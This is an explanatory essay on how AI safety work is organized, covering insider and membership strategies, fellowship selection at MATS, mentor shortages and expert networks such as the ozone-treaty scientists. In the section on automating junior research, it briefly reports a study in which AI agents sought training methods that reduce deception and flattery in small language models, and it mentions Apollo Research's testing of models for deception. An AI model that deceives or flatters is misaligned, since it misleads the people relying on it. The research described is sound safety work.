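# Elite professional networks and broad membership in AI safety

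## Two ways of organizing AI safety work

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, especially from systems too capable for their makers to control. Most of the work so far has been research. Some researchers study the inside of AI models to learn how they produce their outputs, a field called interpretability. Others attack models to find their weak points, or build safeguards around them. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorted published papers by topic, found that attempts to understand models fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025, while work on attacking or constraining them rose from 18 to 60 percent. The 2020 shares are probably based on a few dozen papers, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

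The people who started AI safety work tended to keep it among themselves. Transformer's April 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces this habit to the beliefs that a small group of very able people could solve the problem with enough money and computing power, and that publicity might set off a race to build the technology they feared. (Transformer is a news site whose main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, is also the largest donor to AI safety work.) The fear of publicity had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI. So people in the field wrote papers, advised officials in private and took jobs at AI companies. This is called an insider strategy because it relies on access to decision-makers, whereas an outsider strategy relies on public pressure. The preference for inside work lasted. For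 *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), interviewers asked 17 experts how AI safety might prevent a disaster, and the experts mostly named technical solutions, a safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a fundamental science of AI. Some of them also counted insularity among the field's mistakes.

PauseAI was a different kind of group, open to anyone who agreed with its campaign to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Joep Meindertsma started it in 2023 on Discord, a group-chat service.

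### Three meanings of "broader"

People in AI safety have argued ever since about whether their work should be "broader", and they often mean different things by the word.

One meaning is more professionals. The professional field consists of people who do AI safety work as a job or are training for one. An employer, a funder, or the staff of a fellowship has selected each of them. A fellowship is a funded training program, lasting some months, in which newcomers do research under a mentor. Field-building is the work of bringing people, money and institutions into the field, rather than doing its research or policy work. A field-builder could triple the number of researchers without changing who selects them.

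AI safety could also grow through membership organizations, which almost anyone may join and whose members meet, act together or vote. Membership takes up evenings and weekends, so these organizations stay small for a long time. PauseAI's French chapter, its first to become self-sustaining, had a little over a hundred paying members in mid-2026.

Public supporters are far easier to gain. The counter on *The Human Statement*, a petition run by the campaign group Ekō, shows 340,000 signatures. The petition is based on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers include PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Groups can also pay to reach an audience. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube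 channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with another creator drew 1.6 million. Viewers and signers may never attend a meeting or help choose a leader, even if they agree completely with the campaign.

Much of the disagreement looks different once members are distinguished from supporters. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht argues against organizing a popular movement, but he also counts the public's existing sympathy for AI regulation as one of the field's two main assets. He objects to members, or at least to deliberately recruiting them, but welcomes supporters. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign plan, attacks the respectable policy organizations from the other side in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026). He thinks most lawmakers and laypeople have never heard of the danger,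 so telling them about it matters more than seeming moderate. This is also an argument for more supporters, and it doesn't require members, since paid staff could do all of the telling.

### From federations to professional staffs

The choice between relying on members and relying on staff is much older than AI. *Voice and Inequality* (2004), Theda Skocpol's presidential address to the American Political Science Association, traces how Americans moved in about thirty years from organizations built on members to organizations run by staff.

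In 1955, more than two dozen membership federations each enrolled between 1 and 12 percent of American adults. They included fraternal lodges, veterans' organizations, women's clubs and religious groups, and they had dense networks of state and local chapters. The largest had as many as 15,000 to 17,000 chapters, and every chapter needed 12 to 18 officers and committee leaders each year. Skocpol's research group estimated that the twenty biggest federations alone put 3 to 5 percent of all adults into leadership roles that year. A factory worker could learn to run a meeting and keep accounts in a lodge, where a lawyer who wanted high office had to prove himself to members like that worker. The federations also influenced national policy. The American Legion, for example, drafted and lobbied for the G.I. Bill of 1944.

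The federations then shrank, while the number of national associations rose from about 6,000 in 1960 to about 23,000 in 1990. The share concerned with social welfare and public affairs grew from 6 to 17 percent. Many of the new organizations, such as think tanks and public-interest law groups, had no members. Others had a professional staff and a mailing list.

Skocpol's essay for The American Prospect shows that an organization can have many members who have little involvement or control. AARP, the association for older Americans, had more than 33 million adherents, but only 5 to 10 percent of them took part in chapters, and members did not control the organization. The National Organization for Women had about 800 chapters and 280,000 members in 1993, but no representative tier between the chapters and the national office. By contrast, the General Federation of Women's Clubs had 826,000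 members in 15,168 clubs in 1955, with representative networks in every state. Executives had some reason to like the newer arrangement. Skocpol cites Kenneth Godwin and Robert Cameron Mitchell's observation that members recruited by mail "contribute without 'meddling'".

Parts of her explanation fit AI safety closely. Foundation grants let founders start groups without collecting dues. When Marian Wright Edelman wanted to lobby for poor children, she used money from private foundations to hire researchers and lobbyists, and created the Children's Defense Fund. A founder in AI safety can do the same, since Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money. Groups also needed experts to influence technical policy. After a 1969 law required federal agencies to write environmental impact statements, environmental groups hired specialists who could influence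 those statements, and the groups' staffs grew even faster than the number of groups.

Other parts of Skocpol's history do not apply to AI safety. Nearly all the old federations excluded people by race, and most separated men from women, which repelled younger Americans after the civil rights movement. The Vietnam War then broke the tie between generations of men that had brought new members to the lodges and veterans' halls. AI safety had no such federations. It began with professionals and is now adding members, the reverse of Skocpol's sequence, so her history explains why a new cause easily adopts a staff-run form but offers little guidance on how members fare when they join after the professionals. She also wrote before group-chat servers made it almost free to gather people, though preparing them for responsible work is still slow. PauseAI's organizers say that newcomers arrive faster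 than the federation can take them in.

### Who may join and who decides

Most AI safety work is organized in one of four forms, which range from closed to open. In a selective network, insiders choose who gets in. In a staff-run advocacy group, paid staff decide and speak for the group, and donors and supporters have no vote. A membership organization is more open than either, and a loose protest group is the most open, since anyone who turns up can take part and there is little structure to hold participants to a common position.

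MATS, a research fellowship, is at the closed end because, although anyone may apply, its staff and mentors choose the few who get in. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches online courses on AI safety, is slightly more open because it reaches many more beginners, though its staff still choose whom to admit to the taught groups and what to teach them.

ControlAI is a staff-run advocacy group. Anybody can use its letter templates or join its chat server, but the staff set the campaign. Humans First, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety incubated in early 2026, is also run from the top, though it talks about the grassroots. Its chair, the conservative activist Amy Kremer, and a hired team make the decisions, while local groups sign up for its days of protest. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes one of these protests, against a data center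 in New Jersey in July 2026. Renee Spaziani, who had helped organize it, learned only that day, from a journalist, that Kremer had also helped organize the rally of January 6, 2021. Participants have had little control over the group's direction either. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the group brought Trump supporters and left-wing organizers together in a New York church hall in March, and that its leaders relaunched it as a conservative organization a month later.

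Encode is a membership organization for high-school and college students, who can join a local chapter or start one, while a small national team runs its work on legislation. PauseAI admits nearly anyone who signs its code of conduct. A paid executive team under a board sets its mission and message, and the national chapters decide almost everything else. PauseAI US is a separate organization led by its executive director, Holly Elmore. One of its organizers told the reporter of Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that it welcomes people with any worry about AI if they accept the group's proposed solutions. Its leadership chooses those solutions. Stop AI, which practices civil disobedience, comes closest to a loose protest group. People join through its website or chat server, and a small circle of activists plans the actions.

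The newer group Humans in Control (2026) is harder to classify. It calls itself grassroots and wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 American election, but so far it consists largely of its founder, Vael Gates, and the executive director who succeeded Gates in August, and it is appealing for volunteers.

A group can be easy to join without giving its members much say, and PauseAI is the clearest example. Ben and Severin, two volunteers who looked in 2025 for AI safety groups that a newcomer could join, judged PauseAI the best equipped to absorb new members. Yet since December 2025, a small professional team has replaced its leadership of about twenty people, a shifting subset of whom attended each meeting. Senior volunteers and chapter leaders now give advice through a council, and the central office can revoke a chapter's right to use the PauseAI name. PauseAI's leaders made these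 changes so that the movement could grow fast without losing its purpose, and they may be right. But members now have influence mainly through their local work and have little vote over the organization as a whole. The General Federation of Women's Clubs had similar local meetings in 1955, but it also held elections.

### How many professionals there are

The most detailed count of the professional field, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents. Some 600 do technical research and 500 do other work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same analyst estimated 400 for 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work.

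The analyst listed about 115 organizations and made an informed guess at how many people worked on safety at each, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and output. The list leaves out people who work on safety at institutions that do not use the label, so it misses many academics and much Chinese research. It also overcounts. The estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge was 25 people, but a researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks in question.

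The rise from 400 to 1,100 reflects more than growth. The non-technical figure went up fivefold in three years, but the analyst's own data imply growth of about 30 percent a year, which would little more than double it. Much of the difference probably comes from a longer list of organizations. The total also combines the selective professional field with newer groups, including ControlAI, Encode and PauseAI. PauseAI is listed with 20 full-time equivalents, though at the time it had money for two contractors and volunteers did most of its work.

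The largest uncertainty is how many safety staff the AI companies have. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated that four of them had about 373, or 3.4 percent of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. Around 200 were at OpenAI, where the 2025 count had found 25. The two figures surely rest on different definitions of "safety", since a company may use the word for anything from research on loss of control to the filtering of abusive requests. No reliable count of the whole field exists for 2026. Fellowships alone expect to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people this year, so 1,100 is almost certainly too low, though nobody knows how many of the graduates will find work in the field.

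### The case for each

Even if the professional field were several times that size, it would still be tiny compared with the industry its members hope to restrain. Whether that matters depends on whether AI safety mainly lacks good proposals or the power to get them adopted.

People who want to keep the work with professionals think the hard part is deciding what to propose. Nobody yet knows which laws would make advanced AI safe, and the answer changes with the technology. A small group of trained people can drop a demand that no longer makes sense more easily than a crowd that has marched for it and will feel betrayed. Insiders can also point to results such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the leading companies' models. They owe that access to their credibility with officials, and Leicht thinks a clumsy movement would put it at risk because opponents would blame the experts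 for the movement's worst moments.

Advocates of broad membership answer that officials can fully accept the experts' case and still do nothing, because acting carries political risk and voters aren't asking for it. PauseAI's organizers ran into this problem at their February 2026 conference in Brussels, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them and asked for more public support. Meanwhile, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors has reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy, then an organizer at Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will eventually pass laws on AI and that the organized constituencies that show up will shape them.

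## How the professional field selects and trains people

The case for leaving AI safety to trained professionals depends on choosing the right people and training them well. Fellowships now do much of this selection and training. Newcomers usually start with something easier to get into, such as a student reading group or an online course, and hope that a fellowship will later lead to a recommendation and then a job.

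Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, took this route when it barely existed. During a physics PhD in Australia, he helped run a student group for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. He finished the first AI Safety Fundamentals course (BlueDot now runs courses under that name), applied unsuccessfully to two research institutes, and joined the MATS pilot. He then sent one of its organizers a document on how he would improve the program, and the team invited him to join. His story is one of several in Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving, which funds both MATS and BlueDot, and she deliberately chose people whose careers had turned out well.

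Bergal's team also asked 329 people in 2023 what had most influenced their careers. A quarter listed a university group among their top four influences, a fifth listed the careers service 80,000 Hours, and 2 percent listed MATS. The answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022, when MATS had barely begun, and the funder running the survey had paid for many of the groups that people named. The result still fits Bergal's stories, in which a student group or a retreat often comes before any fellowship. Student groups turn few people away, but their members have already been selected by a university, and the groups in the stories were mostly at Harvard, Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford.

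### From an open course to a fellowship

Newcomers in 2026 can choose among dozens of programs, which form a rough ladder. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) divides it into four steps. The first step is open to anyone and includes weekend hackathons and studying course materials alone. The second is introductory courses, such as BlueDot's, which have a low bar for admission. The third is a first research project under a mentor, for example through SPAR, a remote program that took about 300 people in one recent round. The top step includes MATS and the fellowships run by Anthropic and OpenAI.

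Few people seem to work their way up through a series of fellowships. Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 people from nine of the more advanced fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that only 12.4 percent had done another fellowship first. The true share is probably higher, since people tend to leave less competitive programs off their LinkedIn pages.

Research fellowships have many more applicants than places. MATS admitted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, its first open round, and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many research fellowships now admit fewer than 3 percent, and estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish one in 2026. The acceptance rates come from the author's own research, which was still unpublished. More people get a place somewhere than these rates suggest, because the same people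 apply to several programs. Someone with a 3 percent chance at each of five fellowships would have a 14 percent chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent, but they probably aren't, since the programs look for similar things.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is a successful applicant's account of applying for autumn 2026. The applicant had written mathematics papers but had no machine-learning experience to show. Applying took 35 to 40 hours, more than half of which went into writing about 4,500 words of answers for nine "streams", the small groups in which fellows work under particular mentors. Eight streams and two other fellowships rejected the applicant, who also did badly on a coding test. But OpenAI's safety team liked one of the essays, held a 25-minute interview and made an offer, which the applicant dropped out of a master's program to accept.

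Successful applicants get 10 to 12 weeks with a mentor, along with a stipend, housing and money for computing. People who are rejected do most of the work of applying. If a thousand applicants each spent 25 hours on a round, that would add up to about twelve years of full-time work.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS has published an unusually full record of how a fellowship selects people (MATS, 2026). It produced the record from internal data in May to help design the autumn selection, and the record lists no individual author. MATS was therefore evaluating its own selection process, though several of the results are unflattering.

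MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of 31 short analyses in the record, follows the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. A language model first removed the tenth or so who clearly fell short, then graded the remaining 1,991 against written criteria. On the empirical track, which most people chose, research skills made up half of the total score, technical skills 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. The grading cut the pool to 804. Mentors took part only in the last stage, when each stream reviewed its own applicants. They ranked 189 people, of whom MATS made offers to 126 and put 63 on a waiting list. The acceptance rate was 5.7 percent, slightly higher than the year before.

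MATS measures how well a score predicts admission by how often a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A score with no predictive value would give 50 percent. In the empirical track, the total score gave 82 percent when success was defined as being ranked by a mentor. This result is partly circular, because a low score kept most people from reaching the mentors. Among applicants who reached them, the figure was 68 percent.

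Predicting good work is harder. Mentors rate their fellows on skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in these ratings in the three cohorts before summer 2026. MATS summarizes this as less than 25 percent, which is true of only one cohort. The figures for new applicants could be lower, because in two of the cohorts MATS fitted at least seven measures to about 60 people, and seven random numbers would explain more than a tenth of the variation by chance. The figures could also be higher, because mentors rated only people who had been admitted, and it is harder to detect what a score predicts when everyone's score is similar.

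In MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, people who got in had outscored those who didn't on a coding test 70 to 78 percent of the time, but the scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. The correlations in the three cohorts were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

That conclusion may be too strong. Applicants with poor coding scores got in only if they were strong in other ways, which can hide the value of a good test. Suppose a program admits the top 5 percent of applicants on the sum of a coding test and an unrelated measure. If both matter equally for later performance, and their sum has a correlation of 0.5 with it, the coding test has a correlation of 0.35 with performance among all applicants but only about 0.07 among those admitted. If only the other measure predicted performance,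 the coding test's correlation among those admitted would be about −0.30. MATS's results fall between these values. Its selection was less mechanical than this calculation assumes. Still, the test probably has some value, though perhaps less than reviewers gave it.

A small experiment in 2026 supports this. MATS sent 14 people on to the mentors because of their coding scores, although their total scores were too low. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that mentors ranked five of them and none of the 14 weakest people who had advanced in the normal way. The total score also barely correlated with results on a work test Anthropic designed (0.05 among 87 applicants). Those 87 had already passed the earlier stages, so this comparison has the same problem as the mentors' ratings.

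MATS thinks it can use its scores to identify applicants who are unlikely to do well, but it calls fine ranking within the top fifth "largely guesswork". It admits about one applicant in eighteen, so most of its hard choices are between applicants in that fifth.

### What a selection score can do

A selection score's predictive validity is its correlation with later performance. A validity of 0.5, roughly what MATS found in two of its three cohorts, means that the score explains a quarter of the variation in performance.

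Imagine 2,200 applicants whose scores and later performance both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), with a validity of 0.5. The 110 who would perform best are the top 5 percent. If the program admits the 110 with the highest scores, it catches about 24 percent of the truly best, or 26 people. That is nearly five times better than a lottery, which would catch five or six, but the program still turns away 84 of the people it most wanted. Its fellows' average performance is 1.03 standard deviations above that of the pool. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread. In a normal distribution, about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the average.)

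If the program instead admits 440 people, or 20 percent of the pool, it admits about 64 of the truly best, or 58 percent of them. The fellows' average falls to 0.70 standard deviations above the pool's average. The 330 extra people average 0.59, and about one in nine of them is among the truly best, compared with one in four of the first 110.

The better policy depends on how unequal people's contributions are and how many resources it takes to train each person. If a few exceptional researchers produce most of the value, missing 84 of them is a heavy loss, and admitting more people may be worth the extra resources. If every fellow draws on the same scarce mentor hours, admitting fewer looks more sensible. Real talent may not follow a bell curve, and the illustration assumes that 440 people would be trained as well as 110, which would be false if the same mentors had to train them all.

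A falling acceptance rate is poor evidence that fellows are getting better. More applicants give a program more to choose from, but a prestigious program also attracts people who have learned what its selectors like. In MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, mentors' average ratings over four cohorts were 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10. The mentors differed between cohorts, and they may judge each group against its own standard. People who have watched MATS closely disagree about whether its fellows have improved, and these ratings can't settle the question.

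### The shortage of mentors

Late in 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Many said that plenty of promising juniors want to enter the field, but that there are too few senior researchers to supervise them, and that supervision gets worse when one person takes on too many. Organizations with money to spend therefore hire only people who can already work without supervision.

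This also explains why fellowships matter so much. An organization that cannot risk a hiring mistake wants to hear from someone it trusts who has worked with the candidate. A professor's praise counts for little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship gives a known researcher three months to watch someone work. Some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them see four or five times as many people.

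A simple model shows why the shortage is slow to cure. It is an illustration, and its numbers are guesses. Let S(t) be the number of mentors in year t, m the number of trainees each mentor takes in a year, and q the share of trainees who eventually become mentors. If a tenth of mentors leave every year and a trainee needs three years to become a mentor, then

S(t+1) = 0.9 S(t) + m q S(t−2)

If each mentor takes two trainees a year and a fifth of trainees become mentors, then m = 2 and q = 0.2. If the number of mentors is multiplied by the same factor g each year in the long run, the equation becomes g³ = 0.9g² + 0.4, which gives g = 1.185. The number of mentors then grows by about 18.5 percent a year and doubles in roughly four years.

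Suppose a funder pays every mentor to take four trainees rather than two, and each trainee gets half the attention and is half as likely to become a mentor. Growth stays at 18.5 percent because it depends only on the product of m and q. The funder pays for twice as many trainees but gets no additional mentors. If q falls by more than half, the larger program slows the field's growth.

The model leaves out experienced researchers who arrive from universities or industry. They can mentor much sooner, so recruiting them would ease the shortage faster than another program for students. The model also leaves out the effect of selection standards on the supply of mentors. MATS accepted only 27 percent of mentor applicants for its winter 2026 program. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships also admit fewer people than they have room for. Some of the scarcity therefore comes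 from the high standards that programs choose to set for mentors and fellows, though that choice may be wise.

### What becomes of fellows

MATS says that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10 percent have co-founded startups. Marius Hobbhahn, an alumnus, told Bergal that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior such as deception, would not exist without MATS. Clay also estimated about 80 percent across the nine fellowships in his data. He treats the figure as a rough indication because he used AI tools and his own quick judgment to decide who counted, and his data covered only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. He estimated that around 30 of the 647 people worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

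The companies also recruit through their own programs. More than 200 people have been through Anthropic's four-month fellowship since early 2025, and over 35 percent of those in past cohorts then joined the company full-time. Anthropic does not require a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning. But its mentors propose the projects, so fellows learn the field largely through the company's research priorities.

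In Clay's data, 11 percent of fellows did another fellowship afterwards. The share was 20 percent for ERA, a research fellowship that he thinks may act as a feeder for others, and 7 percent for MATS. Repeat fellowships could mean that jobs are scarce, or just that some people take six months rather than three to change careers.

The fellowships' high employment rates partly reflect selection, since the programs choose applicants who are able and already want to work on AI safety, many of whom would have entered the field anyway. In an early survey of MATS alumni, 10 percent said that the program had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14 percent said one to six months. When MATS later asked alumni how the program had helped them, greater skill was the most common single answer, with 32 mentions, but a stronger résumé, professional connections and a mentor's reference together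 had 75. Only 123 people answered that survey, probably the more successful ones. If they are right, a fellowship is partly a credential, which helps its holder get a job without necessarily adding a better researcher to the field.

A fellowship could measure its effect much better by comparing its weakest admitted fellows with the applicants who just missed. MATS has 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list and has scored thousands of other applicants, so it could follow both groups for a few years.

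### Who gets left out

Some people who are narrowly rejected apply again. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and that mentors ranked 15.2 percent of them, compared with 6.2 percent of first-timers. Some had probably improved and others had learned how to apply. But nobody knows how many good people gave up after one rejection, or after the several rejections that are now common, and the data don't include them.

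Rejection letters could be more helpful to applicants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* collected letters from more than twenty organizations. Almost all advised people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which doesn't much help people who have already taken its courses. ML4Good, which runs introductory training camps, has seven versions of its letter for different reasons for rejection, and it invites overqualified applicants to teach.

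Generalists, who run programs, manage offices, hire staff and raise money, have a harder time entering the field, even though organizations report great difficulty finding them. A job opening may draw hundreds of applicants, but almost none know AI safety well enough. The usual way to learn it is a fellowship, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that fellowships select for research skill. Generalists therefore have to get in through personal connections. Those who are hired are often junior people committed to the cause, while experienced managers from other fields stay out. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, which suggests that it sees the gap.

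*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* said that there was almost no pool of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. A reader objected that environmental, labor, health and civil-rights movements have employed such people for decades, and that the Sierra Club, an American environmental organization, has chapters in every state. The objection seems right. The federations that Skocpol studied trained many organizers, and an experienced organizer could probably learn the basics of AI safety faster than a young researcher could learn to run an organization.

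Researchers from other fields can lose points in MATS's scoring for the empirical track, which multiplies an applicant's research skill score by 0.6 if their experience is distant from the streams' work. Someone with top marks throughout would lose a fifth of their total. The discount is reasonable if relevant experience makes better fellows, but it works against people who would bring something unfamiliar.

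Insiders' references also put outsiders at a disadvantage. References from AI safety organizations predict admission to MATS better than any other kind. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that, among 86 fellows from one cohort, those with such a reference received ratings 0.33 points higher on average. Once MATS accounted for its reviewers' scores, the reference did not improve the prediction. MATS still recommends pointing these references out to mentors, which would give well-connected applicants a further advantage for little gain in accuracy.

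There are still good reasons to keep the bar high. Mentors' time is scarce, and a fellow who needs constant help uses time that another could have had. Bergal, who wants far more field-building, accepts that it can do harm, for example by misrepresenting key ideas to a wide audience or by giving influence to people who end up making the field worse. There is a stronger case for changing the stage at which programs apply the bar. Since written applications predict so little among the better candidates, programs could admit more people to a smaller commitment, such as a four-week trial or a part-time project, and save the long fellowships for those who do well.

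### When AI does the junior work

All this assumes that the field needs more junior researchers. Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer within two to five years, at least to run experiments that someone else has designed. They said AI tools help experienced engineers most, because beginners often accept bad code that a senior colleague would reject.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how far AI can already replace this work. Their AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten measurable faults in small language models, including deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it, checked the result and tried again. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing their own methods.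 The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

The study, which came out of Anthropic's fellowship, was an uneven contest because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. But fellowship projects often consist of this kind of repeated trial, and agents can now do it for a fraction of a stipend.

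Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that funders should stop paying people to run experiments and look for people with good judgment. He thinks the scarce skill is turning a vague worry, such as the fear that a model might deceive its makers, into a question precise enough to test. He expected AI to make people about twice as productive at this, with no leap within 18 months. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea, so human judgment may already add little to the choice of a method. But people had chosen the faults and the tests, which is closer to the skill Africa describes.

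If he is right, selection becomes more important but also harder, because judgment is harder to score than code. MATS has tried a test of "research taste", in which applicants propose explanations for an invented research result and decide what to check next. The test predicted mentors' rankings modestly, about as well as the total score did.

AI could also slow growth in the number of mentors, because a mentor who can hand experiments to an agent has less reason to take a trainee, and trainees are the only source of new mentors in the model above. If each mentor took one trainee every two years instead of two every year, m would fall to 0.5 and growth would stop. AI could instead speed up growth by answering trainees' routine questions, so that each mentor could supervise more trainees without neglecting any.

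In the discussion of Bergal's article, one reader guessed that half of the people who take up AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI as researchers. Another replied that research accounts for very little of what people in the field achieve, and that they do more good by helping others understand the danger and what to do about it. Bergal thinks newcomers can still be useful, since many become useful within a year. If AI takes over research first, the field will need more people who can work with governments, but it offers less training for that work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts only 15 to 20 fellowships for policy and governance. Teichman's interviewees said that much of the necessary knowledge, such as when to raise an issue and whom to persuade first, can only be learned inside a government.

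## How small expert networks influence governments

Insiders who know when to raise an issue and whom to persuade first can sometimes change what a government does. The best-known theory of how this happens comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in his introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas wanted to explain why governments sometimes cooperate on technical problems that few officials understand. He gave much of the credit to epistemic communities, which are networks of recognized experts who share a view of a problem and whose advice governments seek.

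### From uncertainty to institutions

The process begins when officials don't understand how a problem works or what a given policy would do to it, as with the ozone layer. This differs from lacking a fact or misjudging a rival's intentions, which happens often and which officials have ordinary ways of handling. They may not notice their ignorance until a crisis or a discovery shocks them. A politician in this position can't easily tell which policy would help her stay in office or who her allies would be, so the usual political calculations are of little use to her.

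Officials then turn to experts, who explain what causes the problem, what would probably happen under each policy, and sometimes who would gain or lose. Officials still make the choice, but experts narrow it when they dismiss some options as unworkable. Haas recognizes that some officials want support for a decision they have already made, and others want someone to blame if it goes wrong. He argues that experts consulted for these reasons can still push policy in a direction the officials never intended.

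If the experts agree, officials begin to appoint them to ministries, advisory bodies and the staffs of international organizations. The experts can use these posts to write their view into rules and routines. The policy may then outlast the crisis, and even the balance of power that made it possible. Haas calls this last stage institutionalization.

Members of an epistemic community share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Keynesian economists could be an epistemic community, but economists as a whole are only a profession. Haas also argues that an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined its beliefs about causes, while an interest group would carry on. In the politics of whaling, he counts the scientists who studied whales as an epistemic community, but not the whaling industry's managers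 or the environmental lobby. The withdrawal test is demanding, and outsiders can rarely apply it because contrary evidence is seldom clear enough.

AI safety professionals only partly meet Haas's definition. They share the aim of preventing a catastrophe, and many agree on how one could happen. But they have no agreed way to show that a future system would be safe or dangerous, and Haas places groups whose knowledge is disputed closer to interest groups and social movements. On narrower questions, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, they can run tests that skeptics also accept. They will therefore probably have more influence over model testing than over whether companies should build the models.

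The evidence for the theory has a weakness that Haas partly acknowledges. Earlier studies had found that scientists had only a slight and passing influence on American policy. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that most later research looked narrowly at groups of scientists and examined single cases. Researchers probably tend to choose cases in which experts mattered, so their work can show how experts gain influence but provides little evidence of how often they do.

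### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody could see or feel the damage, so without atmospheric scientists governments would have had no issue to take up. In that sense the scientists caused everything that followed, but it is harder to say how much they contributed to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs.

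Some restrictions came quickly and without a treaty. *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* reports that about a year after the chemists went public, Johnson Wax, a large American maker of spray cans, announced it would stop production. Oregon banned CFC aerosols around the same time, and a national ban was in place by October 1978. The science was still in dispute, but manufacturers could replace CFCs in spray cans fairly easily. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, refused to admit there was a problem.

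The scientists kept working, and they had allies in government. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart that follows Haas's account, includes Rowland and Molina, researchers at Harvard and NASA, and Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey, whose team reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. It also includes John Negroponte and Richard Benedick of the US State Department. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) argues that members of this network gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and affected the timing and strictness of the rules. In his account, they did this partly by persuading individuals and partly by taking control of decision-making channels.

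Counting diplomats as members of the epistemic community makes the theory too easy to confirm. If Benedick, the chief American negotiator, was a member, then the community shaped the American position almost by definition. A skeptic could say instead that officials who already wanted a treaty used the scientists to get one.

The other explanation for the treaty is DuPont's change of position. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how the company broke the industry's united front in 1986 by supporting an international cap on the growth of CFC emissions. DuPont had spent about $70 million on possible substitutes in the late 1970s, and it revived that research in 1986. Many observers suspected it hoped to use regulation to create a market in which it already had a lead.

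But DuPont had asked only for a cap on growth, whereas the treaty required industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. That difference is probably the best measure of what scientists and sympathetic officials added. They also had some influence on DuPont's own shift, since Falkner links it to the growing evidence against CFCs.

Companies had more influence once governments had signed. Falkner points out that governments never seriously considered running their own research programs to find substitutes, so they depended on what the chemical companies chose to develop. DuPont spent over $30 million on the search in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. Thirteen producers pooled their safety testing while competing fiercely for the new market. Governments tightened the treaty several times between 1988 and 1995 as replacements became available.

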